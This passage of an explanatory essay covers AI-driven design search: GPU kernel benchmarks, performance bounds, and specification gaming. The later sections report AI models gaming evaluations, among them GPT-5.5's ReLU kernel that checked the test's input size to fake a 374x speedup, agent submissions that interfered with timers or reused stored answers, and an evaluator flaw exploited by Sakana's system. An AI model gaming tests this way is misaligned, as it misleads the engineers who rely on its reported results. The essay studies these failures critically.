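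Excluding codes that split into smaller ones, none of the new codes beat the best earlier figure of merit for its length. At 288 qubits, the best new code reached 11.1, compared with 13.5 for an existing code. The search did find codes that store more information at a given distance, which may suit some uses. However, more search within the same family seemed unlikely to help much. In the third campaign, roughly the last 275 of 500 iterations improved the best score by only 1.2%.

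### Better search strategies and simple sampling

Researchers can try to improve the procedure around the language model that makes the proposals. ShinkaEvolve, from Sakana AI, reduces the number of model calls by choosing parent programs carefully, rejecting near-copies and learning which language models give the best results. For a circle-packing problem that AlphaEvolve had also tackled, it needed only 150 generations and cost about $12.

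*EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) evolves the search strategy too. A strategy determines which earlier programs the model sees and whether it should make a small refinement or a larger structural change. EvoX uses one strategy for a fixed number of trials, then measures how much the best score has risen. If progress has stalled, a language model writes a new strategy based on the record of earlier strategies and the current state of the search. The programs found so far stay in the database when the strategy changes.

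Liu and colleagues gave EvoX and several open-source systems 100 iterations each and compared them with strong human-designed methods.

| Task | Human design | Best other open AI system | EvoX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud data transfer (lower is better) | 626.24 | 645.72 | 623.69 |
| Placing models on GPUs (higher is better) | 21.89 | 26.26 | 30.52 |
| Scheduling transactions (higher is better) | 2,724.8 | 4,329 | 4,347.8 |

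The search strategy made a large difference for GPU placement, where EvoX scored 16% higher than the other systems. Refining a simple rule that picks the least busy processor soon stops helping, and a better solution treats placement as packing items into bins. For scheduling, EvoX was less than 1% better than the other systems, though all the systems beat the human design by a wide margin. For cloud transfer, EvoX narrowly beat the human design, which the other systems did not match.

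These comparisons don't show how well the same language model would do without an elaborate search. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested two simple methods on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. One asks the model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other generates a batch, shows the model a random selection of the programs that ran successfully, regardless of their scores, and asks for more.

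With $20 per problem, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sampling in batches did so on six. The simple methods also finished in one to three hours per problem, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten. The result is notable because Risi works at Sakana AI, which developed ShinkaEvolve, and Gideoni was an intern there. But the researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so luck may have affected individual comparisons.

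The simple methods did not always match AlphaEvolve. On the 11-dimensional kissing problem, both simple methods found arrangements of 438 balls and ShinkaEvolve found one of 402, while AlphaEvolve had reached 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more expert help.

Expert help can make a search look more efficient than it is. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes a hint to place circles at the corners and edges, and the name of a suitable optimisation library. Gideoni and colleagues reproduced ShinkaEvolve's published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in one of three with a prompt that contained little more than the problem.

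Changing the search space helped even more. On one problem, the uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve and all the methods in the study had lowered the best bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions and make it easier to optimise. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482.

Smith's experiment tests more directly whether a loop is worth running. His full system made an agent state a hypothesis, predict its score, write the program, test it and explain any difference from the prediction. He registered his plan in advance, then compared ten versions of the loop with 15 independent programs from the same model. Each version had ten runs of at least 15 iterations.

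At least seven of the ten versions failed to beat the independent programs. The full system averaged 0.794 after 15 iterations, compared with 0.846 for the best of 15 independent programs, and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The best version scored 0.890 with a very short prompt that contained the problem, the baseline and the agent's last attempt. That lead almost disappeared on a held-out test, where the best program from any loop scored 0.877 and the best independent one scored 0.876.

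Smith concludes that such agents sample and recombine what they learned in training, and don't reason beyond it. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one task and one model, GLM-4.7. In the GPU kernel work, a specialised harness likewise brought JustGoal no overall benefit on single input shapes, but repeated testing and AVO's supervising mechanism both helped a lot. A profiler can show an agent where a kernel loses time, which may make iteration more useful for kernels. However, Smith's agents also received detailed feedback, so this can't be the whole explanation.

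### People and machines with the same time

Most comparisons with human engineers use designs that the engineers finished long before the search began. In 2024, METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, published a more controlled comparison called RE-Bench. RE-Bench gave human experts and AI agents the same seven open-ended machine-learning research tasks, including speeding up a GPU kernel.

With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high as the agents. METR set the starting solution at zero on its scale, so a score four times as high does not mean a program four times as fast. The agents used the longer budgets to make many separate attempts and keep the best, so their gains shrank much as the best-of-n calculation predicts. Even so, one agent wrote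 a faster kernel than any of the experts.

Newer agents can make better use of a long session. JustGoal's agent, for example, rewrote its kernel for hours until it outperformed a contest kernel. The comparison was not at equal time, though, because the contest kernel already existed.

The AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo come closer to engineering design. The event has two divisions, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*. In the heuristic division, programmers get as high a score as they can on an open-ended task. In the algorithm division, they must compute exact solutions efficiently. The heuristic division is the closer of the two, since a working program can nearly always be improved.

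In the ten-hour 2025 heuristic final, Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who had once worked for OpenAI, scored 1.81 trillion points, and a specially adapted OpenAI model scored 1.65 trillion, according to GovTech's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions*. His lead was about 9.5%. The model came second, ahead of the other human finalists, according to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel*. Those finalists were among the world's leading specialists.

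In *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, AtCoder announced another match against an OpenAI agent, with one problem spread over two days. Contestants had to wait at least five minutes between submissions, so they could not run thousands of quick trials on the official evaluator.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that OpenAI's system won the 2026 algorithm division, solving all five problems. The win is impressive evidence of programming skill, but it doesn't settle the 2025 contest, because solving exact problems tests a different ability from steadily improving an imperfect design. Even with equal time, an AI system may use far more computing power than a person with a laptop.

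### Cost and the speed of the evaluator

Searches with language models can be quite cheap. The quantum-code project cost about $400 in model use and took 140 hours of computing, for roughly 200,000 candidate codes. Smith's original motif search used about 230 million tokens, which he values at a few hundred dollars, plus $21 for a server. Its best program scored 0.842 on 132 sets of DNA data and ran 11 times as fast as STREME, a standard human-designed tool that scored 0.803. These sums leave out the time people spent building the systems and checking the results.

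The time needed to score designs often limits a search more than the price of the language model does. The table shows how many designs one machine could score in 140 hours, one at a time. The last column applies the bell-curve calculation to random search.

| Time per evaluation | Example | Designs in 140 hours | Average best (standard deviations above the mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | Quick check of a quantum code's k | 252,000 | 4.6 |
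| 45 seconds | Estimate of its distance | 11,200 | 3.9 |
| 10 minutes | Exact calculation of its distance | 840 | 3.2 |
| 5 hours | One version of AlphaEvolve's program for the matrix exponent | 28 | 2.0 |

A crude proposer can make up for many poor guesses if each evaluation takes only two seconds. When an evaluation takes five hours, the search can test far fewer guesses, so each one has to be good, and it makes sense to pay for a stronger model or an expert's advice.

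Cruz-Benito and colleagues saved time by running the evaluator in stages. The two-second check rejected about 30% of new generating programs, the distance estimate ranked the promising codes, and only about 400 codes went on to an exact calculation. At ten minutes each, exact calculations for all 200,000 candidates would have taken one machine almost four years. But the quick estimate was sometimes 12 times too high, and the search was selecting for high estimates.

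More machines can shorten a search by testing independent designs at the same time. They help less when each design depends on the result of the one before. If an agent needs 40 successive improvements and each test takes five hours, the tests alone take more than eight days, however many machines are available.

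## How much room do human designs leave for improvement?

More search helps only if a better design exists. Even a perfect optimiser could save only 1.5% of the metal in an ordinary drinks can. For most artefacts nobody knows the best possible score, but we can often calculate a bound on it. If a program takes time T and no program for the same task can take less than T_min, the speedup can be at most T/T_min.

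The bound doesn't guarantee that a program as fast as T_min exists. The gap between a design and its bound is partly room for improvement and partly error in the bound, and it can be hard to tell how much of the gap is due to each.

### The roofline limit

A GPU kernel has to do arithmetic and also has to move data to and from the chip's main memory. If it performs F operations and the chip can do at most Π per second, the arithmetic takes at least F/Π seconds. If it moves Q bytes and the memory can carry β bytes per second, moving them takes at least Q/β seconds. A good kernel does both at once, but it can't finish before the slower of the two:

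T ≥ max(F/Π, Q/β)

Engineers call this the *roofline* limit because a graph of maximum speed against F/Q rises like a sloping roof and then goes flat.

Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes 137 billion operations, because each output needs 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions. The two inputs and the output, stored as 16-bit numbers, occupy 101 MB. Suppose the chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second and its memory can move 8 terabytes per second, the bandwidth of NVIDIA's B200. The arithmetic then takes at least 137 microseconds and the data movement at least 13, so the kernel cannot finish in less than 137 microseconds. If the engineers' kernel takes 170 microseconds, no optimiser can make it more than 1.24 times as fast.

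If the second matrix has only one column, the arithmetic takes 0.03 microseconds. But the kernel still has to read the whole first matrix, which takes 4.2 microseconds, so faster arithmetic would make no difference.

The limit also depends on where the task begins and ends. *SOLAR* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA tool that works out such limits from a program's source code. In one example, the result of one matrix multiplication is used in a second. As separate kernels, the two need at least 1.00 microsecond, because the first has to write its result to memory and the second has to read it back. A single kernel that does both needs at least 0.82 microseconds. Engineers could therefore perfect each separate kernel and still leave room for a 22% speedup.

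### Scoring a kernel by its distance from the limit

In March 2026 NVIDIA published a benchmark that uses these limits, *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026). It contains 235 kernel-writing problems taken from 124 AI models. For each one, SOLAR calculates the "speed of light" on a B200, T_SOL. If the baseline takes T_b and a new kernel takes T_k, the kernel's score is

S = (T_b − T_SOL) / ((T_k − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL))

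Suppose the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100. A kernel that takes 100 scores 0.5, one that takes 75 scores 50/(25 + 50) = 0.67, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. If the limit were 10 microseconds, a kernel that took 50 would still be twice as fast as the baseline but would score only 90/(40 + 90) = 0.69, because it could in principle be five times faster.

Lin and colleagues ran their own AI agent on all the problems. Its median score was 0.732, meaning it closed about 63% of the gap between the baseline and the limit. Across the workloads, a kernel's speedup over the baseline had almost no correlation with how far it remained from the limit. A kernel could be ten times as fast as the baseline and still be more than ten times slower than the limit.

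The 0.732 score is weak evidence about human experts, because the test's baseline was PyTorch code written to be readable and portable, not fast. The agent's solutions then became the baseline for later entries, so a score of 0.5 now means matching PyTorch code that an AI system has already optimised.

By 11 November 2026, an Amazon system had taken first place on all three public leaderboards it entered. The table combines results from *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) with the benchmark's figures for a perfect kernel. The last column is the perfect kernel's speed divided by the achieved speed.

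| Kernels | Score | Speed relative to baseline | Speed of a perfect kernel | Possible further speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 0.823 | 4.04× | about 10× | about 2.5× |
| Chains of operations | 0.819 | 3.62× | about 10× | about 2.8× |
| Low-precision arithmetic | 0.910 | 9.19× | about 38× | about 4.1× |

The low-precision kernels have the highest score but also, at least in theory, the most room for improvement. The score measures how much of the baseline's excess time a kernel removes. When the baseline is 38 times slower than the limit, a kernel can remove most of that excess and still be four times slower than the limit.

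### How a loose bound overstates the room

The last column may overstate the room for improvement. The simplest roofline limit assumes that a kernel reads each number from main memory only once. Fast on-chip memory often can't hold whole matrices, so kernels work through them in blocks and read the same numbers repeatedly. With blocks of 128 rows and columns, a kernel for the 4,096-row product reads each input matrix 32 times. Reading that 2.1 GB of data takes about 270 microseconds, twice the limit we calculated. Larger blocks reduce the amount of data read but need more on-chip memory.

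Huang, Damani and colleagues measured how much the estimated room for improvement changes when the size of the on-chip memory is taken into account. On KernelBench's single operations, PyTorch was on average 4.3 times slower than the simple limit, but only 1.9 times slower than a limit that allows for memory size. For short sequences of operations, it was 21.6 and 10.5 times slower, respectively. Even the stricter limits assume that the chip always runs at its peak rate, whereas real chips slow down to save power or avoid overheating.

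A calculated limit can also be too conservative, so that a kernel runs faster than it. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) mentions kernels that use less precise numbers or skip zeros in the input, which a simple calculation doesn't account for. A better algorithm can also beat the limit. Our limit of 137 microseconds assumes the ordinary method of multiplying matrices, and one application of Strassen's scheme would remove an eighth of the multiplications.

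Such cases make the limits useful for catching errors. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a similar benchmark for Huawei's AI chips, flags any kernel that appears to beat its limit. Either the limit is wrong or the timing is, possibly because the kernel is cheating. A limit can therefore expose an impossible claim even when it is too loose to show how much room is left for improvement.

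### Proven limits in mathematics

For small mathematical constructions, we sometimes know exactly how much room is left. Strassen's scheme for multiplying two 2×2 matrices uses seven multiplications, and Shmuel Winograd proved in 1971 that seven is the minimum. An easier argument shows only that at least four are needed. The scheme has to build four outputs by adding and subtracting its products, and with only three products, one output would always be a fixed combination of the others, which is not true of matrix multiplication. That bound alone would leave open the possibility of a scheme with three fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

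His proof covers multiplications only. Winograd also found a version of the scheme with 15 additions and subtractions instead of 18.

The best known method for multiplying 3×3 matrices uses 23 multiplications. Markus Bläser proved in 2003 that at least 19 are necessary, so an optimiser could save at most four. AlphaEvolve did not beat 23, which could mean that 23 is optimal or that the search missed a better method.

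Sorting offers a similar range of cases. A *sorting network* is a fixed list of steps, each of which compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. There are 24 possible orders for four numbers. Each comparison has two outcomes, so four comparisons can distinguish only 16 orders, and a network needs at least five. Networks with five comparisons exist, so five is optimal. For five numbers, the same counting argument gives a minimum of seven, but mathematicians have proved that a network needs nine.

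Proofs that rely partly on long computer searches have established the fewest comparisons a sorting network needs for up to 12 numbers. For 16 numbers, the best known network has had 60 comparisons since 1969, and the proven lower bound is 55. AlphaDev could not have reduced the number of comparisons for three numbers, because the usual three are already the minimum. It saved a machine instruction without removing a comparison.

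### Limits on optical devices

Researchers can use a simulator to score an optical device, but not to find out how good the best possible device would be. They estimate that with *duality*, a method that relaxes the rules of a problem and adds a penalty for breaking them.

Suppose a device has one pixel, x, which must be empty (0) or full (1), and its performance is 3x − 2x². The best legal choice is x = 1, which gives a performance of 1. If we let x take any value, the maximum is 1.125, at x = 0.75. This is an upper bound on the performance of legal designs, because 0 and 1 are among the values we allowed. We can tighten the bound by subtracting x − x², which is zero at both legal values and positive between them. The maximum of 3x − 2x² − (x − x²) is 1, so the bound now equals the performance of the best legal design.

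For a real device, the unknown is the light's effect on the material at every point, and the rules are that energy must balance in every part of the device. The shape no longer appears in the problem, so the bound covers every shape that fits in the space. A computer then searches for the penalties that give the lowest bound. This search is *convex*, so any local optimum is also the global one.

The room for improvement varies by device. In *Computational Bounds For Photonic Design*, Angeris, Vučković and Boyd (2018) calculated performance bounds for a simulated two-dimensional resonator and found that designs from ordinary local search were often close to them, so a better optimiser would have had little to gain in those cases.

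Chao, Amaolo and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds as blueprints*, studied the harder problem of drawing as much power as possible from a tiny light source by placing a patterned square of material next to it. Ordinary inverse design fell far short of the bound, even when they started it from many different patterns. The bound could have been loose, or the search stuck at local optima. To find out, they turned the solution of the bound calculation into a rough pattern and started the search from there. For the largest squares, this gave designs about five times as good as the ordinary ones and within a factor of two of the bound.

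Most of that gap was therefore room for improvement that ordinary inverse design had missed. The new designs also performed much better than ring resonators, the kind of structure an engineer might choose by intuition. But the study was a two-dimensional simulation with no minimum size for details, so a manufactured device would probably perform worse.

Engineers can't yet compute useful performance bounds for every device. *Heuristic Methods and Performance Bounds for Photonic Design* (2020) noted that the bounds available then did not apply to many practical devices or were very hard to compute for them. Researchers have since extended the method, for example in *Bounds on Efficiency Metrics in Photonics* (2022), which covers measures such as how well a lens focuses light.

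### Where large gains are likely

If nobody has calculated a good bound, the amount of past work on a design is a reasonable guide to how much it can still be improved. In *KernelShift*, Huang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 79 kernels for an Arm processor, each with an expert version for comparison. The agents could compile, time or inspect their code up to 40 times per kernel. The table shows the best agent for each source of kernels.

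| Source of the expert kernels | Experts' speed as a share of the hardware limit | Best agent's share | Best agent's speed relative to the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ncnn, a library for neural networks on phones | 7% | 19% | 2.74× |
| llama.cpp, a program for running language models | 8% | 16% | 1.95× |
| SIMD Loops, Arm's collection of short routines | 37% | 50% | 1.56× |
| KleidiAI, Arm's hand-tuned kernels | 43% | 30% | 0.70× |

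The agents gained most where the expert kernels were furthest from the limit. They lost to the kernels that Arm had tuned by hand for KleidiAI, but those were only six of the 79. Results varied even more between individual kernels. For one simple rescaling step in llama.cpp, the expert version was 1.3 times as fast as plain code, and the agents' versions were typically six times as fast as the expert version. For some matrix products with 4-bit weights, the expert version was 25 to 29 times as fast as plain code, and the agents' versions reached 57% to 69% of the expert version's speed.

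The more the experts had improved on plain code, the less the agents tended to improve on the experts (rank correlation −0.69 across all 79 kernels). Part of this correlation is automatic, because both improvements are ratios that include the running time of the experts' code. If that code happens to be slow for a kernel, the experts' advantage over plain code shrinks and the agents' advantage over the experts grows, even if the agents do no better than usual.

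Libraries also leave room for improvement because they have to serve many users. In a separate test, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote 18 kernels, each for one fixed matrix shape, for use in two language models. The kernels ran about 1.5 times as fast as llama.cpp's general versions. With them, the complete models processed prompts 1.30 to 1.57 times as fast, but generated text only 1.04 to 1.10 times as fast, because memory speed limits generation more and the new kernels didn't replace every operation.

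New hardware is another likely source of large gains, since engineers have had less time to learn how to use it. Qu and colleagues point out that libraries don't yet use the fastest features of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips for most low-precision or combined operations. Consistent with this, low-precision kernels had the highest average speedup of the three groups in the table of Amazon's results.

Arm's SME2 instructions are a counterexample. They multiply matrices in dedicated storage and require a different style of programming from Arm's earlier instructions. On six kernels, code from three of the five models tested in *KernelShift* fell to less than half its earlier speed relative to expert code. Arm's engineers had already tuned kernels for SME2, and most of the models rarely managed to use the new storage. In another test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna reached 14% of expert speed with only the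 old instructions and 9% when it could use both sets, though it had been told in the prompt not to fall back on the older ones. New hardware leaves a lot of room for improvement only until experts have tuned code for it, and an optimiser has to be able to program the hardware to use that room.

A design that has received little effort can also leave little room for improvement if the operation is simple. Huang, Damani and colleagues found that a standard implementation of batch normalisation, another rescaling step, was already within about 10% of its limit.

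Other designs are far from their limit but still hard to improve. Plain matrix products were among the kernels on which Amazon's system remained furthest from the speed of light. On one problem, a matrix product followed by an addition, its kernel was 4% slower than the baseline. *KernelArc* (2026) describes another system's attempt at the same problem. A single agent got stuck below the baseline, while a team of agents reached a score of 0.546, closing about 17% of the gap between the baseline and the speed of light. The team's kernel still used NVIDIA's own matrix library, but with better settings and the addition folded into the same step. NVIDIA's engineers have worked on that library for many years, so much of the remaining gap is probably there because the bound is too optimistic.

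Heavily optimised parts should usually yield small gains, like the 10% to 15% savings in OpenAI's and AMD's circuits. The gravitational-wave detectors are an exception. Physicists had spent decades improving the standard layout, but the simulated gains were still up to fivefold. Most of that effort had gone into one family of layouts, leaving others almost unexplored.

The exponent for multiplying large matrices also had more room for improvement than decades of tiny gains suggested. OpenAI's new approach closed a third of the remaining gap between the exponent and 2, the simple lower bound. If OpenAI's claimed proof that no method can do better is correct, the other two thirds of the gap can't be closed.

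## What happens when the specification leaves something out?

An optimiser can also get a high score without improving on a human design. The score measures how a design behaves in the evaluator, while the engineer cares about how it behaves in use. The two agree fairly well for most designs, but a search selects the designs with the highest scores, so it tends to select designs that score better than they perform in use.

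Suppose that a legitimate kernel can be at most twice as fast as the baseline, and that one candidate in 100,000 triggers a fault that makes the evaluator report a hundredfold speedup. A random search of 1,000 candidates has a 1% chance of hitting the fault, a search of 100,000 has a 63% chance, and a search of a million is almost certain to hit it. The search then ranks the kernel that triggered the fault above every legitimate one, so the engineer would have got a better kernel by stopping earlier.

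Specification gaming can arise without any intention to cheat. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) present 32 surprising results from evolutionary search, many of them examples of gaming. They chose these from 90 submissions, so the collection shows how many forms gaming can take, but not how common it is. In one case, the program GenProg had to repair faulty sorting code. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, and the search found a version that always returned an empty list, which passed.

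### A circuit that used more than its wiring

In a 1996 conference paper, *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson used a genetic algorithm to design a circuit directly on an FPGA, a chip with a grid of small logic cells that software can reconnect. The algorithm controlled 100 of these cells through a string of 1,800 bits.

The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, ideally by producing a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, but Thompson didn't provide one. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while the waves take roughly 100,000 times as long to repeat.

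The score was the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. Small measurement errors gave some credit to circuits that just connected the input to the output, and the search got stuck on them until Thompson adjusted the score to give them zero. The algorithm then ran for 5,000 generations of 50 circuits, testing each circuit for five seconds. The whole experiment took two to three weeks.

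The final circuit worked with only 32 cells. Thompson identified them by holding cells at constant values and checking whether the circuit's behaviour changed. Some of these cells had no connected path to the circuit's output. One cell's own output was not connected to anything, yet holding the cell constant severely disrupted the circuit. Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Engineers who design digital circuits ignore these effects, but nothing in the search ruled them out.

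Thompson had wanted the search to use the chip's full physics, so he considered this a success. However, his specification did not cover other conditions. The circuit worked perfectly over the 10°C range in which it had evolved, but its output became unsteady at 43.0°C and at 23.5°C. Lehman and colleagues write that it worked only at the laboratory's temperature, which is a stronger claim than Thompson's measurements support. When Thompson moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the same final population was within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new position, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

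In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular wave by itself, from transistors on a real circuit board. One of the resulting circuits worked as a radio receiver, using the tracks on the board as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own wave. The specification described the output wave but didn't require the circuit to generate it.

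### Tests that cover too few cases

ReLU, a common step in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others unchanged. KernelBench tested kernels for this step on 1.6 billion random numbers between 0 and 1, so the correct output was the same as the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned the input unchanged if its dimensions matched those in the test. This kernel appeared to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch, the largest speedup in the benchmark.

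For inputs of any other size, the program ran a normal, correct kernel, so testers who varied only the size would have found nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues kept the size the same and changed the values. When they made every input negative, the output was wrong by as much as 1.

They kept the size the same because engineers often write fast kernels for one particular size. For example, GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel for a task with 64 channels that was 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch, partly because the number of loop steps was fixed at compile time. A company that always uses 64 channels loses nothing by using such a kernel, but hardly any user of ReLU can guarantee that the inputs will never be negative.

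A search can also fit its tests less blatantly, as Frostbite's lower score on held-out programs suggested.

### Measurements that go wrong

Even a thorough set of tests does not protect against a faulty evaluator. In a case that Lehman and colleagues collected, Robert Feldt used evolutionary search to design software for braking aircraft as they land on an aircraft carrier. The search produced almost perfect scores suspiciously early. The highest-scoring programs applied a force too large for the simulator to store, so the simulator recorded it as zero and scored the landing as perfectly gentle.

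In February 2025 Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer had written kernels that were often 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's. Outside users quickly found problems, including a kernel with a claimed speedup of about 150 times that was really about three times slower than the original. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check, and said it would revise its claims. Researchers at the company later published a benchmark meant to be harder to game.

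NVIDIA ran into the same problem while building SOL-ExecBench. Lin and colleagues report that their checks rejected 589 of the agents' submissions, or 14.5%. The largest group, 6.4% of all submissions, used less precise arithmetic than the task required. Others interfered with the timing functions (3.3%), did work that the timer did not record (2.5%), or reused stored answers instead of calculating new ones (1.6%).

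The 14.5% is a share of attempts, not of finished kernels. It may be too low because some tricks could have escaped the checks, or too high because an AI judge made some of the decisions. It also isn't always clear what counts as a trick, since the benchmark allows less precise arithmetic on some problems if the results stay within tight limits.

### The best of many equal designs

A score can also be too high by chance. Suppose every kernel in a search really takes 100 microseconds, and random timing errors have a standard deviation of 2 microseconds. If we time each kernel once and choose the fastest, the winner will look faster than it is.

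| Equal kernels tested | Average best measured time (µs) | Apparent speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96.9 | 3.2% |
| 100 | 95.0 | 5.3% |
| 1,000 | 93.5 | 6.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 90.3 | 10.8% |

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimiser's curse* in 2006. Each measurement is unbiased, but the choice favours kernels whose errors make them look better. Gains of this size matter because many reported leads over expert kernels are no larger.

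The effect remains when the designs differ in true speed. Suppose the true times also vary, with a standard deviation of 1 microsecond around an average of 100. The variance of the true times is then 1 and the variance of the errors is 4, so only a fifth of the variance in the measurements comes from real differences between kernels. The kernel with the fastest measured time out of 100 will appear to be about 5.6 microseconds faster than the average kernel, but its expected true advantage is only about 1.1 microseconds.

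Smith and Winkler recommended correcting for this by reducing noisier estimates more. Engineers can also time the winner again and report only the new measurement, which is fair because it played no part in the choice. Repeating a measurement does not help if the error is the same every time, as with the quick distance estimates in the quantum-code search.

### When a surprise is a discovery

Some unexpected solutions are valid. In one experiment in Lehman and colleagues' collection, researchers searched for ways a damaged six-legged robot could still walk. They asked for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground, including the one in which no foot ever did. They thought the last case was impossible, but the search found a gait in which the simulated robot turned over and walked on its elbows. The researchers accepted it as valid because it moved the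 robot without using its feet.

Another search produced a lens system that performed twice as well as two types of solution from an earlier study, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. An optical engineer would have ruled this out, but nobody had thought to specify a limit on thickness.

To separate the two, one can ask whether the people who wrote the specification would still want the design once they understood how it worked. They would want the elbow gait but not the lens. The answer can depend on how the design will be used. Thompson's circuit might be acceptable in one temperature-controlled instrument, but a manufacturer could not sell thousands of copies without testing the design on other chips. The models in OpenAI's processor test may have gained speed by leaving out performance counters, which some customers need and others never use.

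Some of the kernels from KernelBench are also hard to classify. One task was to calculate running products of 32,768 random numbers between 0 and 1. These products soon become too small for the computer to distinguish from zero. GPT-5.5's kernel filled the output with zeros beforehand and stopped calculating each row when its product reached zero, which made it 4.3 times as fast as PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues count this as gaming. Based on the code they published, though, the kernel seems to give the right answer for all ordinary finite inputs, because a product that has reached zero stays there. It fails only if an infinity or an invalid number appears later in the row. The speedup may not carry over to other data, since the kernel saves no work on rows whose products never reach zero.

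In three other tasks, the correct output was always zero. One program, for example, replaced all positive numbers with zero and later did the same to all negative ones. In all three tasks, GPT-5.5's code skipped the calculation and returned zeros, with speedups of 71, 34 and 235 times. Its answers were correct for every possible input, so no test of correctness could have rejected them. Zhang and colleagues excluded the tasks because the speedups did not measure skill at writing kernels. In a real product, an engineer would be glad to learn that the calculation was unnecessary.

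They kept three more tasks in which some models achieved more than tenfold speedups by removing redundant steps. The outputs of these tasks still depended on the inputs.

### What held-out tests catch

Held-out tests are good at catching shortcuts that depend on the input values in the original test. On 35 of KernelBench's 250 tasks, at least one of the seven models wrote a kernel that passed the original test but failed Zhang and colleagues' hidden ones. Of these 35 tasks, 26 were among the 100 with a single operation, where a shortcut is easiest. Negative inputs caught the most failures. Some failures came from formulas that are accurate for numbers between 0 and 1 but lose accuracy for larger or much smaller ones, rather than from attempts to game the test.

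To find out what the hidden tests had missed, Zhang and colleagues had two AI models examine the code of 453 kernels that had passed and were faster than PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six. After checking these by hand, the researchers judged that two were legitimate and four, or 0.9% of the 453, were cases of gaming.

That figure may understate the number of wrong kernels. One judge flagged another eight, which the researchers describe as incorrect simplifications whose errors happened to stay within the permitted tolerance. The other flagged another 34, mostly for how they handled unusual inputs such as invalid numbers.

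One of the four survivors, a kernel by Kimi K2.6, shows why changing the scale or sign of random inputs is not enough. The task was to average a penalty over a table of predictions:

penalty = max(0, 1 − prediction × target)

Each column of the table has its own target, but the kernel applied the targets to the rows instead. Suppose a table has two rows, both (1, 0), and the targets are 1 and −1. The correct penalties are 0 and 1 in each row, so the average is 0.5. The kernel would calculate 0 and 1 in the first row but 2 and 1 in the second, for an average of 1. The real test averaged over about a billion random entries, so the difference almost disappeared. An input with a regular pattern would have exposed the mistake.

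Held-out tests also lose their value if the optimiser can learn from the results. In another of Lehman and colleagues' cases, Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from getting faster. He tested each mutant separately and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying themselves during the test. When he randomised the inputs, programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that raised their speed, so some of them passed. Although he never showed the programs the results, removing those that failed selected for those that could pass.

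Zhang and colleagues warn that kernel-writing agents might adapt in a similar way if they can see which hidden tests they fail. A benchmark can at least give a lower score to kernels that fit only the visible tests. For Huawei's CANN Bench, Gao and colleagues publish 20 test cases for each operation and hide 80. If all 100 cases count equally, a kernel that works only on the public ones can score at most 36 out of 100 under the default weights.

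### Proofs

Equivalence proofs, which chip designers already use, don't depend on anyone choosing the right test inputs. For the ReLU shortcut, a solver would quickly find a counterexample such as −1, where the correct output is 0 but the kernel returns −1. The kernel that used the wrong targets would fail too.

Proofs are harder to use for kernels than for digital circuits, because a correct kernel need not produce exactly the same output as the original. Suppose a computer rounds every result to three digits. If it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 in that order, it gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101. Fast kernels often add numbers in a different order from the original, so engineers would have to prove that the difference in output stays within a limit. Real and colleagues proved similar limits on the error of their evolved mathematical functions, but those programs had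 only a few operations each.

A proof also applies only to a model of the artefact. A program that checks digital logic would classify Thompson's unconnected cells as safe to remove, because in its model they could not affect the output. On the real chip, changing them disrupted the circuit. A proof that two kernels calculate the same thing does not cover their speed, so it would not have caught interference with the timer.

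### Tests in the real system and on real hardware

Engineers can measure a new kernel's effect on a whole program by installing it in the software that will use it. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) did this for 31 tasks based on real changes to PyTorch and to two systems for running language models. It tested each kernel on its own, then checked whether the AI model using it was still accurate and how fast the whole system ran. On average, the models it evaluated completed only 18.71% of the tasks. The AI models using the new kernels kept their accuracy in 47.65% of cases, and the whole system ran at about the same speed as before.

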